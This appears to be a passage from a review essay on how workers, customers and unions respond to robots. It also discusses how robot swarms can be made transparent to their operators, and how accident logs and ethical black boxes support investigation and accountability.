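Some complaints were about how robots had been set up, not about faults. Soraa and Fostervold (2021) studied automated carts at a Norwegian hospital, where a nurse was in a lift with a patient from the recovery ward when a cart overrode the controls. They ended up in the basement, where they had to wait until the cart had finished with the lift. The cart was apparently working as intended. Someone had set up the system so that a delivery could take priority over a patient, and neither a more reliable cart nor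 training for nurses would have changed that.

Rasmussen and colleagues observe that six of the seven barriers involve how the hospital organises its work, whereas the facilitators mostly concern the employee and the machine. Hospitals may therefore be training people to accept robots when they should be changing the workflow around them.

Hospital staff also wanted transparency, but about different things from the large retailer in the 2020 study, which was afraid of losing an item-by-item record. Staff wanted to know what the robot was for, what it couldn't do, who was responsible for it and how it would change their jobs. They would not learn any of this from a screen that shows the robot's route. In three publications, staff worried less about replacement when the hospital presented the robot as a tool to assist them. Whether that reassurance is honest depends on what the hospital does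 with its staffing afterwards.

### What pharmacy customers wanted from the pharmacist

The people who receive a service may also insist on a human. Hägglund, Andtfolk and colleagues (2024), in *Do you wanna dance?*, asked six women in Finland to act as customers who needed emergency contraceptive pills in a simulated pharmacy. A talking robot called Furhat asked them about allergies, illnesses and other medicines, then explained their options. It followed fixed rules that the researchers had written with pharmacists. The women had played the same scene with a human pharmacist about two months earlier, so they could compare the two.

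The researchers turned the interviews into five "personas", or fictional user types. All but one saw a benefit in having a person in the loop or watching over the robot. Six participants are too few to show how common this preference is, but the reasons are informative. One persona wanted a button to call a member of staff if something went wrong. Another would have asked a pharmacist afterwards whether she had understood correctly. A third liked the robot because it wasn't a person and couldn't judge her, but wished it would speak more quietly.

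These customers wanted a pharmacist nearby, but not necessarily in the conversation, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. This might suit customers well but put pharmacists in the awkward position of being responsible for advice they did not hear.

### Objections that a better robot would not remove

In five of the publications that Rasmussen and colleagues reviewed, hospital employees feared that robots would replace them. Some feared this even though they recognised that the robot was useful. Seeing a robot's limits in practice seemed to reduce the fear, but only two publications support this and the reviewers have low confidence in it.

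Others kept their jobs but liked them less. Barrett and colleagues (2012) studied UK hospital pharmacies with robots. The assistants, whose main work was stocking medicines, came to feel that "even the robot had downgraded their work". Pharmacy staff had little influence over how the hospital introduced the robots, and they had to keep rearranging their routines around the machines' limitations. Rasmussen and colleagues also mention nurses and service staff who felt that they were under surveillance or had to take on less popular tasks. Employees in this position might resent a robot even if they agree that it works perfectly.

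Surveys suggest that many people want protection from these effects. For *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the EU's polling programme, Eurobarometer, interviewed 26,400 people (RTÉ, *EU poll shows strong support for AI protections at work*) in April and May 2024. Overall, 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, though this ranged from 48% to 86% between countries. According to CEPIS's *New Eurobarometer Report*, 70% thought these technologies improved productivity, and 84% thought they needed careful management.

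Large majorities also supported rules to involve workers in the design and adoption of technology (77%), ban fully automated decisions (74%) and limit automated monitoring (72%). If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% must have viewed robots and AI at work positively and also supported the ban on fully automated decisions. So people who want restrictions often do not oppose the technology.

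These figures are not specific to workplace robots. The questions about attitudes combined robots with AI, so some respondents might have been thinking of chatbots. The "fully automated decisions" might be about hiring and dismissal, in which case the 74% is weak evidence of whether people think a robot should ask before it moves. The respondents were also members of the public, most of whom had probably never worked with a robot.

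Europeans were less positive about recent digital technologies in 2024 than in 2017, although they had presumably had more contact with them by then. The share who thought these technologies had a positive effect on the economy fell by 13 percentage points to 62%, and the share who saw a positive effect on society fell by eight points to 56%. This complicates the idea that people warm to technology as they get used to it. More people (66%) saw a positive effect on their own current job than on society, so much of the worry may concern other people's jobs, or their own in the future.

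The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports mostly positive experiences with AI tools, but also that technologies for monitoring and managing workers can increase stress. The survey was about AI tools rather than robots, but a robot with cameras could also be used to monitor workers. Showing that the robot never collides with anyone won't reassure a worker who objects to being filmed.

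### Hyundai Motor and the Atlas robot

Hyundai Motor's largest union made such an objection on 22 January 2026, when it announced that no robot would enter the factory floor without an agreement between workers and management. It was referring to Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics that was not yet on Hyundai's Korean production lines. According to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall*, Hyundai plans to start using Atlas in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where there is no union resistance.

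The union's main argument was about cost. It estimated that keeping one position on the line staffed around the clock takes three workers, who cost about 300 million won a year. The Korea Herald cites industry estimates that an Atlas robot costs 200 million won to buy and 14 million won a year to maintain. On these figures, a robot that did the work of all three would pay for itself in less than nine months.

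Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer at Kyonggi University, told the newspaper that Atlas might soon master one or two specific tasks, but that replacing skilled workers on a large scale would probably take decades. A robotics researcher at a state-run institute expected Atlas to need at least four to five years to become really usable in a factory, and far longer to earn back its cost. Even if they are right, the union may have been right to worry this early, because workers usually have more bargaining power before a machine arrives than after the company has learned to manage without them.

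The fire crews had worried that robots would fail, but the union worried that they would work well enough to replace its members. A perfect safety record would therefore have reassured the fire crews and made the union's members more worried. Lee Su-jeong (2026), in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*, quotes the union as saying that workers could not welcome the robots "no matter what happens". The union's members saw other threats to their jobs too, and the union complained that Hyundai was moving production to Georgia, where the company planned to raise capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028.

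The dispute became part of the year's wage negotiations. In June, 92% voted to authorise a strike, and Stan (2026) reported in *Hyundai robot strike* that the workers were demanding a veto over the robots. In *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, Lee Min-hyung (2026) described the aim more broadly as protection for jobs. The union then struck for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Pay and retirement were also under negotiation, so the strikes were not only about robots.

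The two sides reached a deal on 25 August, and about 61.5% of voting members approved it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* lists higher pay, bonuses, company shares and 500 new technical jobs by 2028 among the deal's terms. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) adds that the company and the union will hold further talks on employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses. They also agreed to share information on new projects, according to The Korea Times. None of these reports mentions a veto over robots.

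Hyundai said after the vote that both sides recognised AI and robotics as essential to the future of mobility, but the vote doesn't show that the workers had accepted Atlas. They voted on a package that the union valued at 40.84 million won per member, and someone could have voted for the money while still opposing the robot.

The promise of further talks may be worth a lot or very little. Chang recalled that the union fiercely opposed smart factory technology in 2014, and that Hyundai now uses it throughout its operations. He also said companies often test new technology abroad first, so it is proven before it reaches their domestic plants. If Atlas follows this route, the Korean workers may join the discussion only after engineers have settled most of the design in Georgia. Šabanović's objection to consulting users too late would then apply here too.

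### Conditions by occupation

Nearly all of these groups want people to keep control, but they mean different things by it. A fire officer wants to choose between a drone's suggestions, and a nurse wants to be able to override a robot that is already at work. The Hyundai union wanted a say in whether the robot would be introduced at all.

| Group | Source | Contact with the robots | Control they wanted | Other conditions | Concerns beyond performance |
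|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire staff, UK and Spain | Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues | Description only | A person decides, robots are semi-autonomous | Little training, clear summaries, timestamped data | Researchers did not ask directly about job losses |
| Volunteer firefighters, Switzerland | Li and colleagues | One exercise with remotely controlled drones | A person chooses between the drones' suggestions | Repeated practice, filtered messages, information they can check | Too much reliance on drones |
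| Nurses, Singapore | Tan and colleagues | Demonstrations and small trials | Nurses can override the robot | Training in working hours, fast technical help, no extra work | Human touch, professional role, cost |
| Hospital staff, several countries | Rasmussen and colleagues | From none to long-term use | Influence over how robots change their routines | Usefulness, training, clarity about the robot's role | Replacement, surveillance, unwanted tasks |
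| Pharmacy customers, Finland | Hägglund and colleagues | One role-play | A pharmacist within call | Accurate advice, confirmation that the robot has understood | Privacy, freedom to choose a person |
| Car workers, South Korea | The Korea Herald and Stan | Atlas not yet in their plants | Union agreement before any robot arrives | Protection for jobs | Replacement, production moving abroad |

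## What must robots show their users, and does showing more increase trust?

People can only overrule a robot sensibly, or choose between its suggestions, if they can tell what it is doing. Transparency is the extent to which they can tell what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Professionals have asked for quite different amounts of it. The large retailer in the 2020 interviews wanted to know where every item was and why, while the fire crews wanted digested information.

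Researchers often divide transparency into three levels, following a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. As Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, the model draws on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, understands it and anticipates what will happen. Suppose an officer is tracking fifty robots as they move through a smoky office building. At level one, her tablet might show that 46 robots are working and that they are on the third floor. Level two adds the reason, perhaps a rising heat reading on the landing. Level three adds a prediction that they will finish in about four minutes and shows how uncertain the result will be, since smoke at the east end may hide people from the sensors.

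Designers apply the levels rather loosely. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, assigned a log of other operators' last three commands to level three. Such a log might help an operator predict what the robots will do, but the operator still has to make the prediction.

People can also learn about a robot from how it moves. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. The paper measures predictability as the average log-probability, per step, of the robot's whole path given its real goal. It measures legibility as the probability that an observer assigns to the real goal after seeing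 only part of the path, with more weight given to early recognition.

Moving in a way that reveals a robot's destination early can conflict with moving in the way people expect. If a robot drives straight towards two neighbouring doors, an observer might give each door a 50% chance until the last moment. If it swings out wide to the left, the observer might be 90% sure of the left door after two metres, but a colleague who already knew where it was going would find the detour odd. In a narrow corridor, the detour might also put the robot in somebody's way.

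### Operators, bystanders and managers

The officer with the tablet needs all three levels for the group as a whole, plus a warning about any robot that needs attention. Sometimes two people share this job. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) describes a rescue in which an operator assigns groups of robots to areas and an analyst examines pictures of possible casualties. The operator mainly needs to know which areas the robots have missed, while the analyst mainly needs to know how far to trust a picture.

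Bystanders have no tablet to consult and may have only a few seconds to understand what a robot is doing. At the Swiss fire exercises, bystanders were unsure who owned the drone. Clear markings and movement that is easy to interpret would help them more than an explanation of the swarm's reasoning.

A manager decides whether to buy a robot swarm and which jobs to give it, so she needs to know its general limits, such as the conditions in which its designers tested it. She seldom needs to know why a robot turned left. She may also need stored logs to investigate an accident, but those serve a different purpose from a live display.

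Experiments on displays have mostly tested people in the operator's position, so there is much less evidence about what works for bystanders and managers.

### Why a swarm is harder to explain

When a single robot enters a stairwell, its software may contain the whole reason, such as a planned route to a heat source. A swarm may end up on the third floor without any such plan, because one robot moved away from a neighbour, another followed to stay in radio range, and a few more responded to a heat reading. To explain the swarm's behaviour, someone has to piece together these local events, even though some of the robots may be out of contact.

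Showing the officer everything wouldn't solve this. If fifty robots each report a room as occupied or empty, there are 2^50 possible combinations of reports, about a thousand trillion. The number of robots reporting the room as occupied has only 51 possible values, from 0 to 50, and the officer can read it at a glance. But she can't tell from that number which robots disagreed or whether they all looked in from the same doorway, so a summary is useful only if it keeps the details that matter for her decision.

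### Showing every robot or showing the group

Roundtree and colleagues compared the two kinds of display in an experiment with simulated drones. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 drones over a city map. Each group had to find the best of several sites for its base, move there, then repeat the process, much as a bee colony looks for a new hive. The drones could do this on their own. A group committed to a site when 30% of its drones favoured it, and moved when 50% did. Participants could send more drones to look at a site, tell a group to abandon one, or order a move once support had reached 30%.

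One display showed all 800 drones as moving symbols, coloured by whether they were still exploring, favoured a site or had committed to one. The other replaced each group with a single icon, divided into quarters that grew brighter as more drones entered each state. The researchers analysed data from 28 people for each display and also ran the simulation without an operator.

| Average result | Every drone shown | Groups shown | No operator |
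|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the situation | 65% | 90% | |
| Decisions in which the group chose the best site | 75% | 88% | 74–75% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Overall workload score | 62 | 57 | |
| Mental demand (part of the workload score) | 19 | 24 | |

People who saw every drone decided faster than the drones did alone, but on average they chose the best site hardly more often. People with the group display raised the rate of choosing the best site by about 14 percentage points. They also found the task more mentally demanding, although their overall workload score was lower. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people could watch behaviour emerge on the individual display but had to infer it on the group display.

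The group display's advantage in choosing sites is smaller than it looks. The chosen sites had an average value of 92 with the group display and 90 with the individual one, on a scale from 67 to 100. The difference was not statistically significant. Many of the wrong choices were probably almost as good as the right one, but choosing the second-best room would not be good enough in a search for casualties.

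The researchers did not assign people to displays at random. Participants at Oregon State University used the individual display, and those at Vanderbilt University used the group display. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the result, though the Oregon participants reported slightly more skill at video games, which should have helped them if anything. Both displays also let people open windows with exact figures, and 16 of the 24 questions about the situation depended on these windows. The researchers did not ask about trust, so the experiment shows which display people understood better but not which they would trust.

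It can be hard to decide what a display should leave out, as a small problem with lost drones shows. When a group moved its base, a few drones sometimes stayed behind and kept exploring a site that the operator had told the group to abandon. The site's information window could still show some support, and the researchers think this may be why some people repeated a command they only needed to give once. They suggest that the display could show zero support as soon as the operator gives the command. That would be simpler but false, whereas a label such as "three drones out of contact" would avoid the confusion without hiding anything.

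The group display isn't always better. In an earlier study that Roundtree and colleagues cite, abstract displays did worse than individual ones when people had to guide a swarm to or away from a place. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) combined both displays with two kinds of drone software, one that let the drones reach a consensus by themselves and one that required the operator to bring it about. No single combination gave the best transparency. A fire service would probably do best with a group view that lets the officer bring up individual robots, since a technician fetching a stuck robot needs to know exactly where it is.

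Showing users what robots will do next may be more useful than adding detail about what they are doing now. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators controlled a robot swarm with delayed communication. When the display showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later, these operators did as well as those who had no delay.

### What swarm experts would ask

Naiseh and colleagues asked 26 swarm experts what a swarm should be able to explain. An online questionnaire described drones searching for survivors after a hurricane and presented two problems, one where the swarm suddenly stopped on its way and one where it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each problem and wrote the questions they would ask to find the cause. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up.

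| Category | Times in explanations | Times in questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualty? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why did the swarm take this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why is this group of robots searching this area? |
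| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

The experts often blamed communication but seldom asked about it, so a display designed only around the questions people ask could leave out one of the most likely causes. The frequencies also depend on the two problems in the questionnaire. A swarm that stops on its way prompts explanations about routes, and one that misses casualties prompts explanations about disagreement. If the questionnaire had described a flat battery and a collision, hardware might have been the most frequent topic.

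The participants were developers and researchers, not people who would use a swarm at work. Going by the percentages in the paper, twelve were researchers, six PhD students and two lecturers, and six worked in industry. Many of their questions would help an engineer repair the swarm. One asked about the "response threshold function", roughly the rule that determines when a robot responds to a signal. The answer would not help a fire officer during a fire. Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and suggest using it as a starting point for studies with other groups.

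The experts also had only a picture and a short description, so their explanations were guesses. For the missed casualty, they suggested that another group of robots should have found the person, that the plan had included too few robots, that the sensors' range had been too short, and that the person had moved. All of these sound reasonable. If software produced such explanations without checking them, they would sound just as reasonable but might often be wrong.

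### Explaining a missed casualty

Suppose a person is lying behind a desk in room 14 of the office building, and six robots go in. The robots share their reports, and a common rule marks a casualty if at least half of the reports on a room are positive. One robot reports a person and three report an empty room. The other two lose radio contact before reporting. One positive report out of four is too few, so the officer's map shows the room as clear.

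| Form | What the officer would see |
|---|---|
| Raw data | "Robot 17, 10:42:08, room 14, person: no, score 0.31", followed by thousands of similar lines |
| Group summary | "Third floor searched. 25 rooms clear. No casualties." |
| Useful explanation | "Room 14 may not be clear. Three of the four robots that reported found nobody, and one found a person. Their sensors covered 60% of the room. Two more robots lost contact before reporting. Check behind the desks." |

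The raw data contain the positive report, but nobody will find it in time. If fifty robots each send two lines a second, the officer receives 6,000 lines a minute. She can read the group summary in a second, but it leaves out everything that should worry her.

The useful explanation gives the share of robots that agreed, the coverage of their sensors and the loss of communication. Each figure affects how the officer should read the others. Agreement among three out of four robots is less reassuring when they saw only 60% of the room. The two missing reports could also have reversed the result, because if both had been positive, three positive reports out of six would have been enough to mark a casualty. The explanation leaves out routes, scheduling and the design of the rule, which an engineer would want later but the officer doesn't need in order to decide whether to send someone in.

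It is harder to make sure that this explanation appears at all. The experts in the survey knew that the swarm had missed casualties because they had read it in the questionnaire, but the officer sees a room marked as clear and has no reason to ask why. The system would have to flag doubtful rooms without being asked, but not so many that the crew ends up searching the whole building by hand. One solution might be to list the cleared rooms from most to least doubtful, so that a crew with time to check only three could start at the top.

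### Do people trust a more transparent robot more?

A large questionnaire experiment suggests that they do. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) showed 322 online participants pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. Each person saw one of eight versions, which varied whether the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability were low or high.

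Explainability, legibility and predictability all increased acceptance of the robot and trust in its performance. Explainability and legibility also increased moral trust, which concerns traits such as sincerity, but predictability had no significant effect on it. None of the three changed how anxious people felt about the robot. The researchers found no interactions between them, so there was no sign that explanations helped only when the robot was legible.

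When people rated the robot's transparency, they seem to have been partly responding to a general impression. Making the robot more explainable affected how predictable people thought it was more than making it more predictable did. The effect sizes (partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a change accounts for) were 0.12 and 0.07. This may be reasonable, since a robot that announces it is going to charge also tells people what it will do next. But the scale measures whether people feel they can predict the robot. Researchers would have to ask people what the robot will do next and check their answers to find out whether they actually can.

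The participants also had nothing to lose if the robot never reached its charger. They only looked at pictures and were closer to bystanders than to operators. The experiment is good evidence that transparency improves people's opinion of a robot, but weak evidence that they would depend on it in a fire.

In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* (San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano, 2025), 24 participants worked next to a real robot arm, building small structures out of blocks, some of which were on the robot's side. Each wore a headset that tracked their gaze, and if they looked at one of the robot's blocks for long enough, the robot pushed it towards them. Everyone tried three versions of the system, in varying order. In the low-information version, a sound played when the system had identified a block. In the middle version, the headset also displayed the block's name and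 picture. In the high-information version, the robot then waited until the person had confirmed the choice by looking at an "accept" button for two seconds.

The middle version worked best. People placed a block every 11.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.1 seconds in the high version, and the low version fell between the two. They rated their understanding of the situation at 6.7 in the middle version, 6.3 in the high version and 5.3 in the low one. In interviews, 17 of the 24 expressed mistrust of the low version because the sound didn't show them which block the system had identified.

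The high version mostly added a decision and told people little more about the robot than the middle version did, so this result is not good evidence that people can have too much information. The extra time came from asking for approval. Comparing the low and middle versions is a fairer test of information, and more information helped in that comparison. Ten participants thought the confirmation was unnecessary for building with blocks, though many said they would want it in a dangerous job.

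Patel and colleagues come closer to testing whether people can have too much information. They put 18 students in pairs and gave each pair nine robots, which had to move six objects to a goal within eight minutes. Each student controlled the robots through a tablet and played four games, each with a different display. One display gave no information. The central display put labels and direction arrows on the robots. The peripheral display put icons for robots and objects at the edge of the screen, with a log of the partner's commands. The mixed display combined the central and peripheral displays.

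The students preferred the mixed display, which combined the other two, and found it the best for understanding their partner. But overall trust was highest with the peripheral display and second highest with the mixed one, while the central display did no better than having no information. The mixed display ranked third, behind the other two, for how clear the information was and how well the students understood the robots.

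These rankings are uncertain because only 18 people took part. The statistical test shows that trust differed among the four displays, but the researchers report no test of whether it was higher with the peripheral display than with the mixed one. The points scored did not differ significantly between displays, though the students improved from game to game, which may have hidden an effect.

Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with transparency. In Heron and Lau's pilot study, people trusted the responsive robot more. It might tell someone that it could see they were frustrated and suggest working through the problem together. People learn little from this about how the robot reaches its answers or how likely those answers are to be right.

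In one of that study's two puzzles, people had to identify a suspect among 24 by asking yes-or-no questions, and the robot knew the answer. In the other, they had to work out a location from technical logs that the robot couldn't see. The robot could make the same friendly offer to reason together in both, but people had much less reason to rely on it in the second. The advantage in trust also shrank as spoken communication broke down, so a warm manner may not help much in a noisy factory.

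### Overload and reliance on wrong answers

Several experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues worried that explanations would interfere with operators' work. One pointed out that an operator who has to read an explanation in an emergency may react more slowly. Naiseh and colleagues add that people often ignore explanations that seem to delay their task. They also describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues (2022), who gave people no explanation, a detailed explanation from every robot, or a filtered version. People preferred the filtered explanations, which also led to more trust and a better understanding of the swarm.

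An explanation can also be out of date. If a robot loses contact after reporting a clear corridor, the display may still show it as clear after the fire has reached it. One expert thought it might be better to hide outdated information. But an officer could assume a blank space means there is no danger, so it is probably safer to show when the last report arrived.

A more serious danger is that a convincing explanation makes people rely on the robots when the robots are wrong. Suppose a swarm reports 100 rooms clear and is wrong about ten of them. A crew that can't tell which reports are wrong accepts 60% of them and searches the other rooms by hand, so it accepts about 54 correct reports and six wrong ones. If a fluent explanation raises acceptance to 90% for every room, the crew accepts 81 correct reports and nine wrong ones. It trusts the swarm more and searches fewer rooms, but it misses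 three more people if each wrongly cleared room has someone in it. A better explanation might lead the crew to accept 80 of the correct reports and only two of the wrong ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can lead to overtrust, but none of these experiments was designed to test whether an explanation makes people accept wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to include some wrong answers on purpose and count how often people accept them with and without the explanation. A trust questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because the crew's rating would go up whether the explanation was useful or merely convincing.

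The share of robots that agree could be especially misleading. If each of four robots independently misses a casualty 20% of the time, all four will miss the casualty in only one of 625 searches. But if they carry the same type of heat sensor and smoke blinds them all, they could all miss the person every time. The display would show 100% agreement in both cases, so the officer also needs to know how well the sensors were working.

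## How can anyone establish what the robots did, and who answers for it?

An officer who knows exactly how well the swarm's sensors are working may still send a crew to the wrong room. The fire staff who spoke to Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues expected questions about how such mistakes happened, so they wanted the robots to store timestamped data.

Accountability involves reconstructing events and deciding which people or organisations must answer for them. Deciding who was at fault is guesswork without a reconstruction, but people can still disagree about it even when they agree on every event.

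Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, want people who investigate robot accidents to ask the same questions. They imagine a neighbour who finds an elderly woman on the floor while her household robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. Her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill for an explanation, and the manufacturer might be unable to find one.

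### What an event recorder stores

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry an event recorder, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor readings and data on the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea but left questions open, including which data to record, how often, over what period and how to keep the data private.

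In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) answered some of these questions with a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. They called the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such robots without one, not because it judges anyone's ethics.

Under the draft, a recorder holds one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A second record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe what the robot did. In one example, a wheeled robot's record contains its battery level, the angles of both wheels, eight infrared readings and a numbered decision to turn left, with the reason "obstacle detected".

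By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands whenever they occur. However, the draft makes nearly all of these fields optional, presumably because robots differ so much, so a manufacturer could comply without logging any decisions.

The recorder holds a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. One of the draft's examples has 400 records. At one record every two seconds, these would cover just over 13 minutes, so someone would have to save the data soon after an accident. A real recorder could store far more, but it would still overwrite the accident data eventually if nobody saved it.

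Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft acknowledges that one proposed use would break this rule, because a robot that answered "Why did you just do that?" would have to read its own recorder.

The draft protects each record with a checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents. If a storage fault changes a digit, the code no longer matches. But the checksum is non-cryptographic and gives little protection against fraud, because anyone who alters a record can compute a new code to match. A stronger method would include in each record a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that anyone who changed a record would have to change every later one too. If the recorder also sent its latest fingerprint to an outside body at intervals, investigators could detect those changes as well.

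Buyers who want to compare how much investigators could learn from different robots can use IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 (none) to level 5, with separate grades for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot that gives excellent on-screen explanations but stores no data could score well for users and badly for investigators. A fire service buying a swarm could specify the level it requires for each group. A robot with a high score may still be dangerous, because the levels indicate only how much people can find out about it.

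### A staged accident in a warehouse

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested how investigators would use such a log. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident involving a warehouse worker called Paul, who wore a powered frame that helps the arms lift. Paul argued and scuffled with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored advice to take a break and kept lifting boxes alone. A box fell on his face, and a colleague found him unconscious.

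Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen any of this, interviewed the participants and examined the log. The recorder was designed to store 12 values a second, half of them from sensors that measure the wearer's muscle activity and the resulting commands to the motors. Because of a fault on the day, the data from the muscle sensors were missing.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the powered arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle data. They were much more certain that the device had lost power when the box fell, because all the recorded values dropped to zero at that moment. A broken data connection might also produce zeros, but Paul had said independently that the device stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face.

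The senior manager thought that Paul had been upset after the argument and had probably made a wrong movement. Without the recorder's log, the investigators might well have believed this unfair explanation. They criticised Paul for working without a supervisor, but also recommended a fail-safe so that a power failure couldn't freeze the frame under load.

This was a favourable test in some respects. The researchers had planned the power cut, and the recorder could easily capture such a cause. The investigation took one day and concerned one device strapped to one person.

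### Why a swarm's logs are harder to use

In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) say they know of no work on accident investigation specifically for swarms. They recommend recording what each robot does, the robots' positions relative to one another, and every intervention by their operators. Interventions are easy to overlook but important. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines, cited in *Robot Accident Investigation*, found that only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation. Many were associated with people dealing with a fault.

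Each robot has its own clock, and an ordinary quartz clock may drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After a month in a crate, a robot's clock could be wrong by nearly a minute, which is long enough to make an effect appear to come before its cause. The 2022 draft partly addresses this by storing both the recorder's time and the robot's time, but this doesn't align one robot's clock with another's. In the draft's own sample log, a "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command eight records earlier, probably because of a copying error. An investigator who sorted the records by time would think that someone had given both commands at once.

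Robots may also burn, fall into water or get buried, and the records of lost robots are often the most useful. Robots could send their data to a safe place as they work, but a weak radio link may not have the capacity. A text record like the draft's wheeled-robot example takes about 200 characters, so fifty robots each sending one every two seconds would produce about 5,000 bytes a second, which even a slow link can carry. If each robot also sent a camera image every ten seconds, at the 307,200 bytes given in another of the draft's examples, the images would add about 1.5 million bytes a second, or about 300 times as much. A sensible compromise might be to send the text, keep the images on board, and have every robot store the messages it receives from its neighbours. Investigators could then recover at least some of what a destroyed robot had reported.

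These are engineering problems that money would largely solve. A cause is harder to establish when it lies in how the robots affected one another, because no single robot's log contains it.

### Three robots and a blocked exit

Suppose two firefighters are carrying a casualty through the smoky office building. They reach the east exit, which is 90 centimetres wide, and find robots in the way. They can't see well enough to step over them safely, so they turn back and lose two minutes. The logs of three robots contain these entries:

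| Robot | Time in its log | Corrected time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10:46:05 | 10:46:05 | Heat 71°C, limit 70°C. Stop. Send message 7: "Hot here" |
| 27 | 10:45:30 | 10:46:05 | Message 7 received |
| 27 | 10:45:34 | 10:46:09 | Robot 12 in doorway. Cannot pass with 40 cm clearance. Wait |
| 8 | 10:46:17 | 10:46:05 | Message 7 received |
| 8 | 10:46:26 | 10:46:14 | Battery 14%. Returning to entrance. Robot 27 in the way. Wait |

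Robots 8, 12 and 27 all logged the same radio message, which took a negligible time to arrive, so any differences in the times they logged must have come from their clocks. Compared with robot 12's clock, robot 27's was 35 seconds slow and robot 8's was 12 seconds fast. If these errors were left uncorrected, robot 27 would appear to have stopped for robot 12 half a minute before robot 12 was in the way, and an investigator might conclude that robot 27 had a faulty sensor.

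The corrected times show the order of events. Hot air was flowing out through the exit, so robot 12 reached its heat limit in the doorway and stopped there. It was 30 centimetres wide and stood against one side, leaving a gap of 60 centimetres. A person could have squeezed through, but robot 27 needed more room to keep its distance, so it waited in the gap. Robot 8, on its way out to recharge, stopped behind robot 27.

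All three robots worked as intended. Stopping to report heat and keeping clear of other robots are both sensible rules. The exit was blocked because the robots followed both rules in a narrow doorway, so an engineer who examined only robot 12 would find nothing to repair. To check this explanation, investigators could simulate the same scene with one rule changed, for instance by making a hot robot leave the doorway before it stops. If the blockage disappears, they have also found a way to prevent it.

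The logs do not show who chose the limit of 70°C or the clearance of 40 centimetres, or whether anyone tried the settings in a doorway. Someone made those decisions months before the fire, and the evidence is in design documents, test reports and people's memories.

### Who answers when nobody intended the result?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. Matthias argued that if a machine learns and changes its own behaviour, nobody may have enough control to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

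The robots at the east exit followed fixed rules and did not learn, so his argument doesn't apply to them directly. But their group behaviour might be almost as hard to predict, and many people contributed to it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in emergencies, describes how each of these people can pass responsibility to others. Designers say they built only an early framework, testers that the system met its requirements, managers that they followed expert advice, and operators that the system acted by itself, and each of them may be telling the truth.

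Longo relies on a 2021 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who divided the responsibility gap into four. Applied to the blocked exit, they look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | At the east exit |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone did their own part competently |
| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can explain the decision | The officer can't tell her crew why the robots stopped |
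| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The fire service has nothing to tell the casualty's family |
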